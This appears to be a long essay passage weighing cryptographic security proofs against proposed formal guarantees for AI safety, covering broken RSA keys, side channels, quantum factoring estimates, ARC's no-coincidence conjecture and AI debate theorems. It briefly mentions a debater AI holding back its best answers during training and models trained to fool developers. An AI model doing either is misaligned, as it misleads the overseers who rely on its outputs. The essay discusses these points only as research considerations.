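A level 5 proof assumes nothing about the environment, but without a world model, a proof can cover only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it might show that a program never releases a file without the right password, but not that releasing the file would be harmless.

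People are the hardest part of most environments to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a range of human behaviours, and the system would have to be safe under all of them. For example, an engineer might prove that a robot arm stops in time however a person moves, as long as nobody approaches faster than three metres per second. The speed limit is then the only assumption about people that she has to defend. The factoring conjecture is similar in that it covers every efficient algorithm an attacker might use.

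The model may still be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a system takes one step per second, and its owner wants 99 per cent confidence that it will remain safe for a year. Then ε must be no more than about one in three billion. Establishing that by testing alone would take about 300 years of error-free operation, or one year on 300 machines, with conditions unchanged throughout.

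Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term. Engineers proved that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander was free of certain faults, but not that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

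Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was near the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and harm may take years to appear. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly says that such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve the problem soon enough, because AI has helped much more with proving theorems than with building accurate models of the world.

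A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This claim is much easier to prove because it concerns what the machine produces, not how a body reacts. However, it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list of prohibited pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry about complexity by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing, since test results also depend on the assumption that future conditions will be similar. But an explicit assumption can be just as hard to check as a hidden one. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently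 accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker because the system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every action the system might take. The system's own model might also be impossible for humans to understand or check.

### Physical laws as axioms

Supporters of such proofs also reply that physical laws can serve as axioms, much as cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current theories of physics are completely accurate under some conditions. A proof could use those theories if the specification also required the system to stay within those conditions.

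Physical laws are a good answer to part of the objection about empirical assumptions. The law of conservation of energy is an empirical claim, but it holds in every hospital and will still hold next year. Any well-equipped laboratory can test it, and a physicist who refuted it would become famous. It is also self-supporting in Judson and Feigenbaum's sense, since people can judge it without knowing anything about the AI system. We trust such a law for much the same reasons that we trust the factoring conjecture.

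Some assumptions in physics are less secure against an adversary. To derive the behaviour of a gas from its molecules, physicists assume that the velocities of molecules about to collide are independent, an assumption called molecular chaos. Experiments support it very well, but only for gases whose molecules nobody is deliberately arranging. Someone who could control matter finely enough might make it false. This seems unlikely even for a very capable AI system. Still, a proof that relied on molecular chaos would also need an assumption about how finely the adversary could control matter, just as a cryptographic proof needs one about the attacker's computing power.

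Physical laws also leave out most of the facts a safety proof depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from observations. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

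Even with a perfect model, a user would have to know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and that checking every wire and transistor may be impossible in practice. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, so even if she checks every line of the proof herself, she has to take the company's word that it applies to the system answering her.

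## The assumptions about the world inside cryptography

A bank's customer is in much the same position as that chatbot user. Even if factoring is hard and every proof is correct, the machine that made the bank's key may not have followed the procedure the proof assumes. The best reply to the objection starts from the fact that cryptographic guarantees in everyday use also depend on empirical assumptions, which have often turned out to be false even when the mathematics was correct.

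### Keys that shared a prime

A device that generates keys needs a source of randomness, such as the exact timing of keystrokes or network traffic. Suppose two routers have too little randomness and pick the same first prime. One publishes 10,403 as its key and the other 10,807. An eavesdropper can look for a common factor with Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller.

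1. Dividing 10,807 by 10,403 leaves 404.
2. Dividing 10,403 by 404 leaves 303.
3. Dividing 404 by 303 leaves 101.
4. Dividing 303 by 101 leaves nothing, so the greatest common divisor is 101.

She divides each key by 101, gets 103 and 107, and has broken both keys without using a factoring algorithm.

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) reported in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* that this calculation took about 15 microseconds for two 1024-bit keys, although nobody at the time had publicly factored a properly generated key of that length. They scanned the public internet and collected keys from 12.8 million hosts that used TLS, which protects web traffic, and 10.2 million that used SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. With an older collection added, they had 11,170,883 different RSA keys. If these were all 1024-bit keys with properly random primes, the chance that any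 two shared a prime would be less than one in 10¹³⁰.

Heninger and colleagues multiplied all the keys together so that they could compare each key with the product of the others. This took 1.3 hours and cost about $5 in rented computing, whereas comparing the keys pair by pair would have taken 30 years. It gave them the private keys of 0.50 per cent of the TLS hosts, about 64,000 machines, and 0.03 per cent of the SSH hosts. They also recovered keys for a different signature scheme, DSA, from 1.03 per cent of the SSH hosts, mostly because a device that uses the same random number in two DSA signatures reveals its key.

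Nearly all the vulnerable hosts were routers, firewalls and similar devices that generate their keys the first time they start up. At that moment Linux might not have gathered any unpredictable data. Two devices could then pick the same first prime, and pick different second primes only because a clock had ticked in between. Heninger and colleagues blamed the implementations and saw no reason to doubt most keys generated on ordinary computers.

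An earlier failure was more extreme. In 2008 Luciano Bello discovered that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had been making keys that depended only on the type of machine and a small number identifying the running program. This left 294,912 possible keys of each size (Heninger 2017, *Random number generation done wrong*), few enough for an attacker to list them all. If each key was equally likely, at least two machines in a group of about 640 would probably have had identical keys.

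### A back door and a leak

Judson and Feigenbaum describe an almost certainly deliberate failure in Dual_EC_DRBG, which was a standard method for stretching a short secret into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Many people believe that the US National Security Agency built a back door into it.

A simplified version uses powers modulo 23. The designer publishes two constants, h = 2 and g = 8. The generator has a secret state s. It outputs hˢ and then replaces s with gˢ. If s is 5, the output is 9, because 2⁵ = 32 = 23 + 9, and the next state is 8⁵, which is 16 modulo 23. The designer knows that 8 = 2³, so she cubes the output and gets 9³ = 729 = 31 × 23 + 16. The remainder, 16, is the generator's new secret state, so she can predict every later output.

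At realistic sizes, anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find the exponent 3. The hardness conjecture was not false here, and the difficulty of the problem even helped the designer by keeping others from using the back door. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that someone could have chosen the real constants this way, but they could not tell whether anyone had. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

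A device with good random numbers can still reveal its key through a side channel, which is any physical effect of a computation that an attacker can measure. In the small RSA example, the user decrypted 218 by raising it to the private exponent 235, which is 11101011 in binary. After the first digit, the usual method squares the running result for every digit and also multiplies it by 218 when the digit is 1. If multiplying draws slightly different electrical power from squaring, someone with a probe on the chip can read the private key digit by digit.

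Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computation takes can reveal a key, and he and two colleagues extended this to power consumption in 1999. These attacks do not involve factoring, and the security proof does not cover them because it assumes the attacker sees only messages. Programmers now try to write code that performs the same operations whatever the key is.

### Which computers someone can build

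Cryptographers defined "efficient" as probabilistic polynomial time in the belief that no machine anyone could build would be more than polynomially faster than an ordinary computer. That is a belief about physics. In 1994 Peter Shor gave strong reason to doubt it. His algorithm can factor 391, the key from the earlier example, as follows:

1. Pick a random number, say 2, and find when its powers modulo 391 first return to 1. This happens at the 88th power.
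2. Halve 88 and compute 2⁴⁴, which leaves remainder 254.
3. Since 254² leaves remainder 1, 391 divides 253 × 255, but it divides neither number alone. Euclid's method finds that 391 shares the factor 23 with 253 and the factor 17 with 255.

If the number in step 1 is unsuitable, the attacker picks another. At least half of all choices work. Only step 1 is slow on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer evaluates the powers for a huge range of exponents in superposition, and a Fourier transform then finds how often they repeat.

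The mathematics of the attack is sound. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attack on RSA-2048 in a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But its figures, such as an estimate of about 6,190 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), don't account for noise. Real qubits make errors so often that engineers need many of them to make one reliable qubit. No proof can show that a large enough machine can be built.

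Estimates of the hardware required have fallen quickly. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) gives 20 million qubits in 2019, under one million in 2025 and about 23,000 now. The 2025 figure comes from Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), which estimated a running time of less than a week.

In the latest estimate, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 22,593 cat qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error. The team assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. The company has measured an average of 44 minutes, about 1.2 million times shorter, according to UA.News'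 *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that if qubits went about an hour without a bit flip, the attack would need roughly 45,000 of them. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Other estimates from 2026 depend just as heavily on the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates fewer than 100,000 qubits and a month of computing. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that each qubit in this design must connect to ten others, and such a machine might be harder to build than a larger but simpler one. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, propose using individual atoms as qubits. About 102,000 of them might factor the key in 97 days, while 11,000 to 14,000 would take far longer. Two months later,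 *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposed a much larger machine of the same general kind. Cain and colleagues say that today's most advanced processors have at most a few hundred qubits.

Anyone who relies on RSA assumes that nobody will build a quantum computer large enough to break it while her secrets still matter. Unlike the factoring conjecture, this assumption can be true this year and false in ten years.

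### What security proofs leave out

Cryptographers took many years to find good definitions of security, and the small RSA example shows why. The message 10 was encrypted as 218. An attacker who cannot read the message can still multiply 218 by 2³ = 8 and take the remainder modulo 391, which gives 180. The user then decrypts 180 to 20. If the message was a sum of money, the attacker has doubled it without solving any hard problem. A definition that requires only that an eavesdropper cannot recover the message does not rule out this attack. Cryptographers did not settle on one that does until the early 1990s.

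A definition of security can also fail to rule anything out. In the blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), the theorist Richard Lipton recalls a colleague who wanted to prove that an operating system had no leaks. Lipton showed him that every function satisfied his formula for security. The colleague was untroubled and said they would have to find another formula.

In 2021 Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed what this history implies for AI. Christiano had described his research method as proposing an alignment algorithm, trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and then improving the algorithm. He had compared this to the early days of modern cryptography. Dai replied that the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic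 too.

Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks a proof leaves out. He expected that someone like him, with a theoretical background but no special expertise, could do this fairly quickly for almost any system with a security proof. He thought systems fail because people don't care enough about security to act on what theorists already know. He also doubted the comparison between cryptography and alignment, because a cryptographer has to withstand an adversary who already exists, while alignment is more about not creating one.

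He suggested SSH as a test case. One could compare the model in a security proof with a modern implementation and find that the proof had no important gap, that people already knew of one, that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort, or that only an expert could find one with a lot of work. He guessed that people already knew of one. If they didn't, he thought it was probably because nobody had cared enough to look. He said concrete cases of analyses going wrong in subtle and surprising ways might make him more pessimistic.

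SSH itself is such a case. In the early 2000s, cryptographers proved that several versions of its encryption were secure. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published an attack that also worked on one of those versions. Each SSH packet starts with its length, encrypted. The receiver decrypts the length, waits for that many bytes, checks the packet and drops the connection if the check fails. The attacker takes an encrypted block from an earlier conversation, sends it as the start of a new packet, and then adds one byte at a time. The number of bytes the receiver accepts before dropping the connection reveals how it decrypted the start of the block, and therefore part of the old message. Against a popular implementation, an attempt had about one chance in 260,000 of recovering 32 bits.

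The proof was valid, but it treated packets as arriving whole, so it left out the counting of bytes. Experts took years to notice this, which fits the last of Christiano's four possibilities better than the one he chose. A second case came after the exchange, in 2023, when researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that an attacker who controls the connection can, in some modes of SSH, delete messages from the start of an encrypted session without either side noticing. But people who work on SSH repaired both weaknesses once they knew of them, and later proofs have modelled packets that arrive in pieces.

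Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised "provable security" more broadly in a series of papers since 2004. They argue that theorems and proofs in the style of pure mathematics often have limited relevance to whether a system is secure. One of their complaints is about proofs with mistakes in them. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for RSA, and it had become part of industry standards by the time Victor Shoup found a gap in its security proof about seven years later. (Others then found a different proof for RSA.)

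Another complaint is that some reductions are too inefficient to justify the key sizes people use. Suppose a reduction turns a forgery that takes t steps into a factoring method that takes 2⁶⁰ × t steps. By the estimate given earlier, factoring a 2048-bit key takes about 10³⁵ steps, or 2¹¹⁶. The proof then rules out only forgeries that take fewer than 2⁵⁶ steps. That is roughly the number of possible keys in DES, which a purpose-built machine broke in under three days in 1998.

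Oded Goldreich responded in 2006 that the criticism was plainly wrong and rested on misconceptions about theoretical research. It is odd to treat a faulty proof as evidence against proving things, since others found the gap in Bellare and Rogaway's argument because the two had written the argument down to be checked. The two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes agree that it would be snobbish to reject proofs in cryptography for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. They say that writing a proof requires precision and that the proof rules out some attacks, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that the assumptions need testing, in cryptography as in AI safety.

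### How well the objection survives

In these failures, the conjectures held and the systems were insecure anyway, whereas Rainbow and SIKE were broken because their conjectures were false. The objection is therefore wrong if it treats cryptography as having no empirical assumptions. The important difference is between kinds of assumption, and both fields need both kinds.

Someone who still accepts the objection can answer that cryptography's empirical assumptions are narrow, that engineers can build equipment to satisfy them, and that any failure can be repaired without changing the conjecture. In machine learning, by contrast, the safety claim itself depends on the empirical assumption.

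The shared primes fit the first part of this answer well. The faulty component, the random number generator, had a single function, and an engineer can judge it without knowing what the keys are for. She can repair it without changing RSA by having the device gather more unpredictable data before it makes a key. But repairing devices already in use is harder than repairing the design. Heninger reports that in 2013, five years after Bello's discovery, 31,111 SSH hosts, 0.34 per cent of those with RSA keys, still used Debian's weak keys. Hastings, Fried and Heninger (2016) followed up on the 2012 study and reported their finding in the title, *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*. The owners of these machines had no sign that anything was wrong, so empirical assumptions can fail silently in cryptography too.

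Dual_EC_DRBG relied on the narrow assumption that nobody knew a certain exponent. Outsiders could not have refuted it by studying the generator's output. Designers can avoid the need for this assumption by deriving a generator's constants from a public procedure that leaves no room for a secret choice. Users then rely on an assumption that anyone can check instead of on people's honesty.

The assumption that a device reveals nothing except its output covers everything an attacker could measure, now or in the future. Researchers found that timing and power consumption could reveal keys, and later that radio emissions and even the sound of a computer could too. Engineers can close each side channel they know about, but they can't show that they have found them all. A developer has a similar problem in predicting how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

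Quantum computers fit this pattern worst. A user can't control whether other people build one, and if they do, she has to replace RSA with a scheme that relies on a different conjecture, usually about lattices, with a shorter record of surviving attack. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that trust in the replacements depends on the absence of efficient quantum attacks, and they want researchers to put as much effort into looking for such attacks as has gone into Shor's algorithm. A new scheme also can't protect messages already encrypted with RSA, because anyone who recorded them can decrypt them once the machine exists.

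So the claim that cryptography's empirical assumptions are narrow and repairable holds for random numbers but only partly for the rest. The second part of the answer, about how much the proof contributes in each field, is stronger. Hoeffding's inequality gives the developer of a diagnostic model only a margin around her measured error rate. To conclude that the model will do as well at a new clinic, she has to assume that the clinic's patients resemble her test patients, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Her position is close to Alice's in Naor's story.

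A cryptographer might assume that a device picks its primes at random. The assumption doesn't mention messages or eavesdroppers, but she can combine it with a conjecture and a long chain of reasoning to conclude that nobody can read the messages. Checking the random number generator therefore helps her support a much broader claim. Some safety arguments about machines, such as the one about the robot arm, also reach a broad conclusion from a narrow assumption that can be checked, but most claims about trained models do not.

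## Restating safety claims as mathematical conjectures

Some researchers try to shrink the empirical part of a safety claim by restating as much of it as they can as mathematics. People could then study the restated part much as they study factoring. But some assumption about the world always remains outside the mathematics, and how much the restatement helps depends on what that assumption is.

### Forecasts for any sequence of data

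Hoeffding's inequality requires i.i.d. examples, but the theory of prediction with expert advice does not. In each round, several advisers make forecasts, a program combines them into one, and then everyone learns the outcome. The theory's guarantee holds even if an adversary who has seen the forecasts chooses the outcome.

Suppose the advisers are 16 diagnostic models, and each gives a probability that the next patient is sick. The loss is the distance between that probability and the truth, so a forecast of 0.3 costs 0.7 if the patient is sick and 0.3 if she is healthy. For 10,000 patients, the weighted-average forecaster works like this:

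1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the advisers' probabilities.
3. After the diagnosis, multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−0.047 × loss). An adviser that was completely wrong loses about 4.6 per cent of its weight.
4. Go on to the next patient.

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves that after T rounds with N advisers, the forecaster has lost at most √((T/2) ln N) more than the best adviser. Here that bound is about 118. In the proof, the advisers' total weight shrinks whenever the forecaster loses, but it can't fall below the best adviser's own weight. The forecaster therefore can't lose far more than the best adviser, because that would push the total below that adviser's weight.

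If the best model loses 500 in total, an average of 0.05 per patient, the forecaster loses at most 618. But if even the best model loses 5,000, the bound is 5,118, and a clinic could do better by forecasting 50 per cent every time. The i.i.d. assumption has been replaced by the much weaker assumption that at least one model is good. The clinic can check this as the losses come in, although a model that has done well so far may do badly next year.

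The theorem also assumes that the clinic learns the right diagnosis after each round and that no single loss exceeds 1. It is of little use where one mistake can be catastrophic. It compares the forecaster with the advisers on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the forecasts changed those outcomes, as the bank's forecasts did, the comparison leaves out what would have happened if the clinic had followed the best adviser from the start.

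### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, wants to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, for example, but if 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

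The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a formal version about reversible circuits. These are networks of logic gates in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, turns different inputs into different outputs. A circuit C takes a string of 3n bits and returns another string of 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

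- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

When n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P must therefore be special in some way. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns ten final zeros into ten ones. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string can describe and V can check.

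Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* describes a version for neural networks that makes the link to safety easier to see. The network takes 2n bits and returns n numbers. An output of all negative numbers represents a catastrophe, and the safety property is that no input produces one. Testing random inputs could never establish this for large n.

However, V would not prove that a circuit has property P either, because it may accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as it rarely does so for random circuits. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. V has to accept such circuits when they have it, so it will probably accept some that don't. The advice is a reason to think the property plausible, but it does not prove safety.

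### Attacks on the conjecture

Like the factoring conjecture, this conjecture doesn't refer to data, people or any particular year, and anyone can work on it without a company's permission. But the factoring conjecture is that no algorithm of a certain kind exists, whereas this one is that an algorithm does exist. To refute it, someone would have to show that every possible V fails.

A reader of the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that nobody could present a counterexample, because it would have to be an infinite family of circuits with a proof that they all have property P, and that proof could serve as the advice. The Center replied that this rules out only constructive refutations. A mathematician might still show that every V misses some circuit without saying which. So a public challenge of Naor's kind seems impossible, as it was for the knowledge-of-exponent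 assumption.

A claim that a particular V works would be easier to attack than the current conjecture. Critics could generate random circuits and look for advice that V wrongly accepts, and anyone could check their findings. In Judson and Feigenbaum's terms, such a claim would be concrete, while the current conjecture is generic. The Center treats finding a V that works as a research goal.

The Center had to abandon its first version of the conjecture, in which the surprising property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. V could test that without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The property also wasn't surprising, because many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input. Another reader pointed out a problem with building random circuits only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1. Such a circuit always maps an all-zero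 input to an all-zero output, so it never has property P and the conjecture becomes trivial. The Center's suggested generator avoids this by picking each gate from all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. As with factoring, much depends on how the random instances are chosen.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. The Center proved a similar principle about counting triangles in networks of points, but the principle holds for a reason the Center found uninteresting. In experiments, small reversible circuits with property P had obvious structure, but large ones may not. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that the conjecture, together with a further assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. This result also helps critics, because refuting a stronger version would show that the conjecture or the further assumption is false.

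Many theorists expect the conjecture to be false. If "99 per cent" became "100 per cent", it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a circuit never outputs 1, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. The Center and most complexity theorists think that NP = coNP is false. The Center replies that requiring only 99 per cent is crucial, since V then only has to notice that a circuit is not random in some relevant way. Aaronson is still sceptical, and suspects that a network with the property might usually have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

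The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes proving it in a list of research problems. The Center doubts that the conjecture can be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Confidence would then have to come from failed attacks, as it does for factoring. Only a small group of people has worked on the conjecture, for three years, so d is still low.

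### From random networks to trained ones

The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including one that imitates a trained network. Restating it for networks themselves takes care, because some networks with random parameters give nearly the same output for every input and so can't serve as a standard of randomness. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when the question makes sense for random networks. If a network is exponentially wider than it is deep, its outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it fails this condition unless that constant is subtracted from its output.

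The Center has since turned to the related goal of estimating how often a network does something very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to see one catastrophe. Someone who understood the network well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the results.

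The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* generalises this hope as the matching sampling principle. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x. For every network architecture there should be an estimator such that, whatever the network's parameters, some explanation no longer than a constant times their length lets the estimator do three things at every tolerance ε > 0:

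1. It runs in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is "mechanistic".

The contexts prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer. "Mechanistic" means roughly that the estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose it starts with only a rough argument that the average output is 0. If it then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and each gives an output of 1, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would estimate 1. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a mathematical statement that someone could refute.

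There has been real progress on random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later and more personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a standard kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. But this is an average over random parameters, and training produces parameters that are far from random. The Center has made some progress on very wide networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. The researcher admits, however, that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about the structure that training produces, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

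Another obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two equally long programs give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can determine which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its finished parameters might not reveal how it works. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record the network's structure as it forms.

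Aaronson uses RSA to give a possible reason why much of the training record might have to be kept. In a simplified example, the record is a very long number x, and the finished "model" is the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 391. Someone who has x can also work out the remainders for 2ˣ and 5ˣ. She could do the same with a much shorter number, the remainder when x is divided by 352, but to find 352 she would have to factor 391. If 391 is replaced by a number of the size RSA uses, nobody knows how to shorten the record.

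Even a complete solution would leave an empirical assumption about inputs. The Center's researcher concedes that analysing a model cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. He considers it safe to learn this from samples because nothing has shaped the rest of nature to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. That is fair for homework questions, but some users search for requests that make a model fail. A developer would also have to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a program to detect one.

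### What the debate theorems require

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove theorems about debate. They start from a step-by-step procedure that would answer a question correctly but is too long for people to carry out. Some steps are human judgements. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other points to a step she says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by running the procedure herself.

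"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can take exponentially many. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, so a million-step procedure can need no more judgements than a thousand-step one.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the debaters also have to state the probability of a "yes". The theorem then requires a limit K on how sensitive the procedure is to these probabilities. If each one shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most Kδ. To catch a lie large enough to matter, the judge needs on the order of K² judgements, or about 100 if K is 10 and a million if K is 1,000.

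The honest debater must also be able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano had observed in 2020 that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible smaller claims in such a way that nobody can tell which of them is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025):

1. The prover breaks her claim into smaller claims.
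2. The estimator gives each of them a probability.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose an argument needs 100 smaller claims to be true, and the estimator suspects that one is false but can't tell which. She can give each claim a probability of 99 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities makes the conclusion only 37 per cent likely, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't exploit the estimates.

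The same caution would also defeat a correct argument of this form. The theorem therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates barely affect the conclusion. An argument that needs only a majority of 101 independent pieces of evidence easily meets this condition, since its conclusion is still almost certain when each piece is 99 per cent likely. UK AISI notes that most real arguments contain at least one unstable point. The proof assumes that both players already know the truth about such points, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

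When these conditions hold, the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Whether training reaches an equilibrium is an empirical question. The estimator needs a certain factor more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. A debater might also hold back its best answers during training, so training never rewards them. The theorems give no guarantee for questions without a perfect answer.

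These theorems about a game show what follows if players, arguments and judges meet certain conditions. They don't show that the judges' answers are right, and even a perfect debate would reproduce any systematic human error. They also don't define the question. Aaronson points out that the classical theorems behind debate start from a formal statement whose truth is in doubt, and he asks how anyone would write "this AI will be nice" as such a statement.

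### Dividing a guarantee between a network and a conjecture

Cryptographers have separated mathematical questions from questions about the world quite clearly in a narrower problem. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system that would reduce photos to short codes and compare them with the codes of known illegal images. An attacker could try to alter an illegal image until its code changed, or to make an innocent image whose code matched that of an illegal one.

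Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* divides such a system into two steps. A trained network first turns each image into a list of n numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. A random matrix then compresses the list to m numbers. This second step almost always preserves distances between lists chosen without knowledge of the matrix, but an attacker who knows the matrix can find different lists that compress to the same result. For example, if the matrix compresses two numbers to one by computing 1.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, the lists (0, 0) and (0.7, 1.3) both become 0. If the lists may contain only −1, 0 or 1, every list other than (0, 0) gives a result at least 0.6 away from 0.

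With larger matrices, lists that shrink badly still exist even under this restriction. Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find these lists. If they are right, compressing 10,000 such entries to 1,000 numbers distorts relative distances by at most a factor of about 10, even for an attacker who knows the matrix. The usual conjectures, including those about lattices, are not enough to prove this. The evidence for the new conjecture so far is a proof that a certain class of algorithms fails to find such lists, and Vaikuntanathan invites his audience to break the conjecture.

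The first step remains empirical. If an attacker finds two similar images for which the network outputs very different lists, the guarantee about the matrix doesn't help.

### Observed regularities as assumptions

*A perspective on AI safety*, a short essay on a personal website, proposes treating stable observations about large models as explicit assumptions. A researcher would state the assumption and the attacker's powers, derive a defence whose guarantee depends on them, and invite red teams (people who try to make a system fail) to attack the assumption directly. If the defence failed, she could ask whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault. That would ease Duhem's problem of not knowing which of several assumptions has failed.

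The essay's first example is scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as developers use more computing power. In one well-known law for language models, ten times the computing power lowers this error by about 11 per cent. A developer can test that by training a larger model, but no one can infer the worst reply to a hostile request from an average over ordinary text. A safety proof would usually need a stronger assumption, such as that a certain pattern of internal activity is present whenever a model is deceiving someone. The red team could refute this with one case of deception in which the pattern was absent, but it would have to establish that the model really was deceiving someone.

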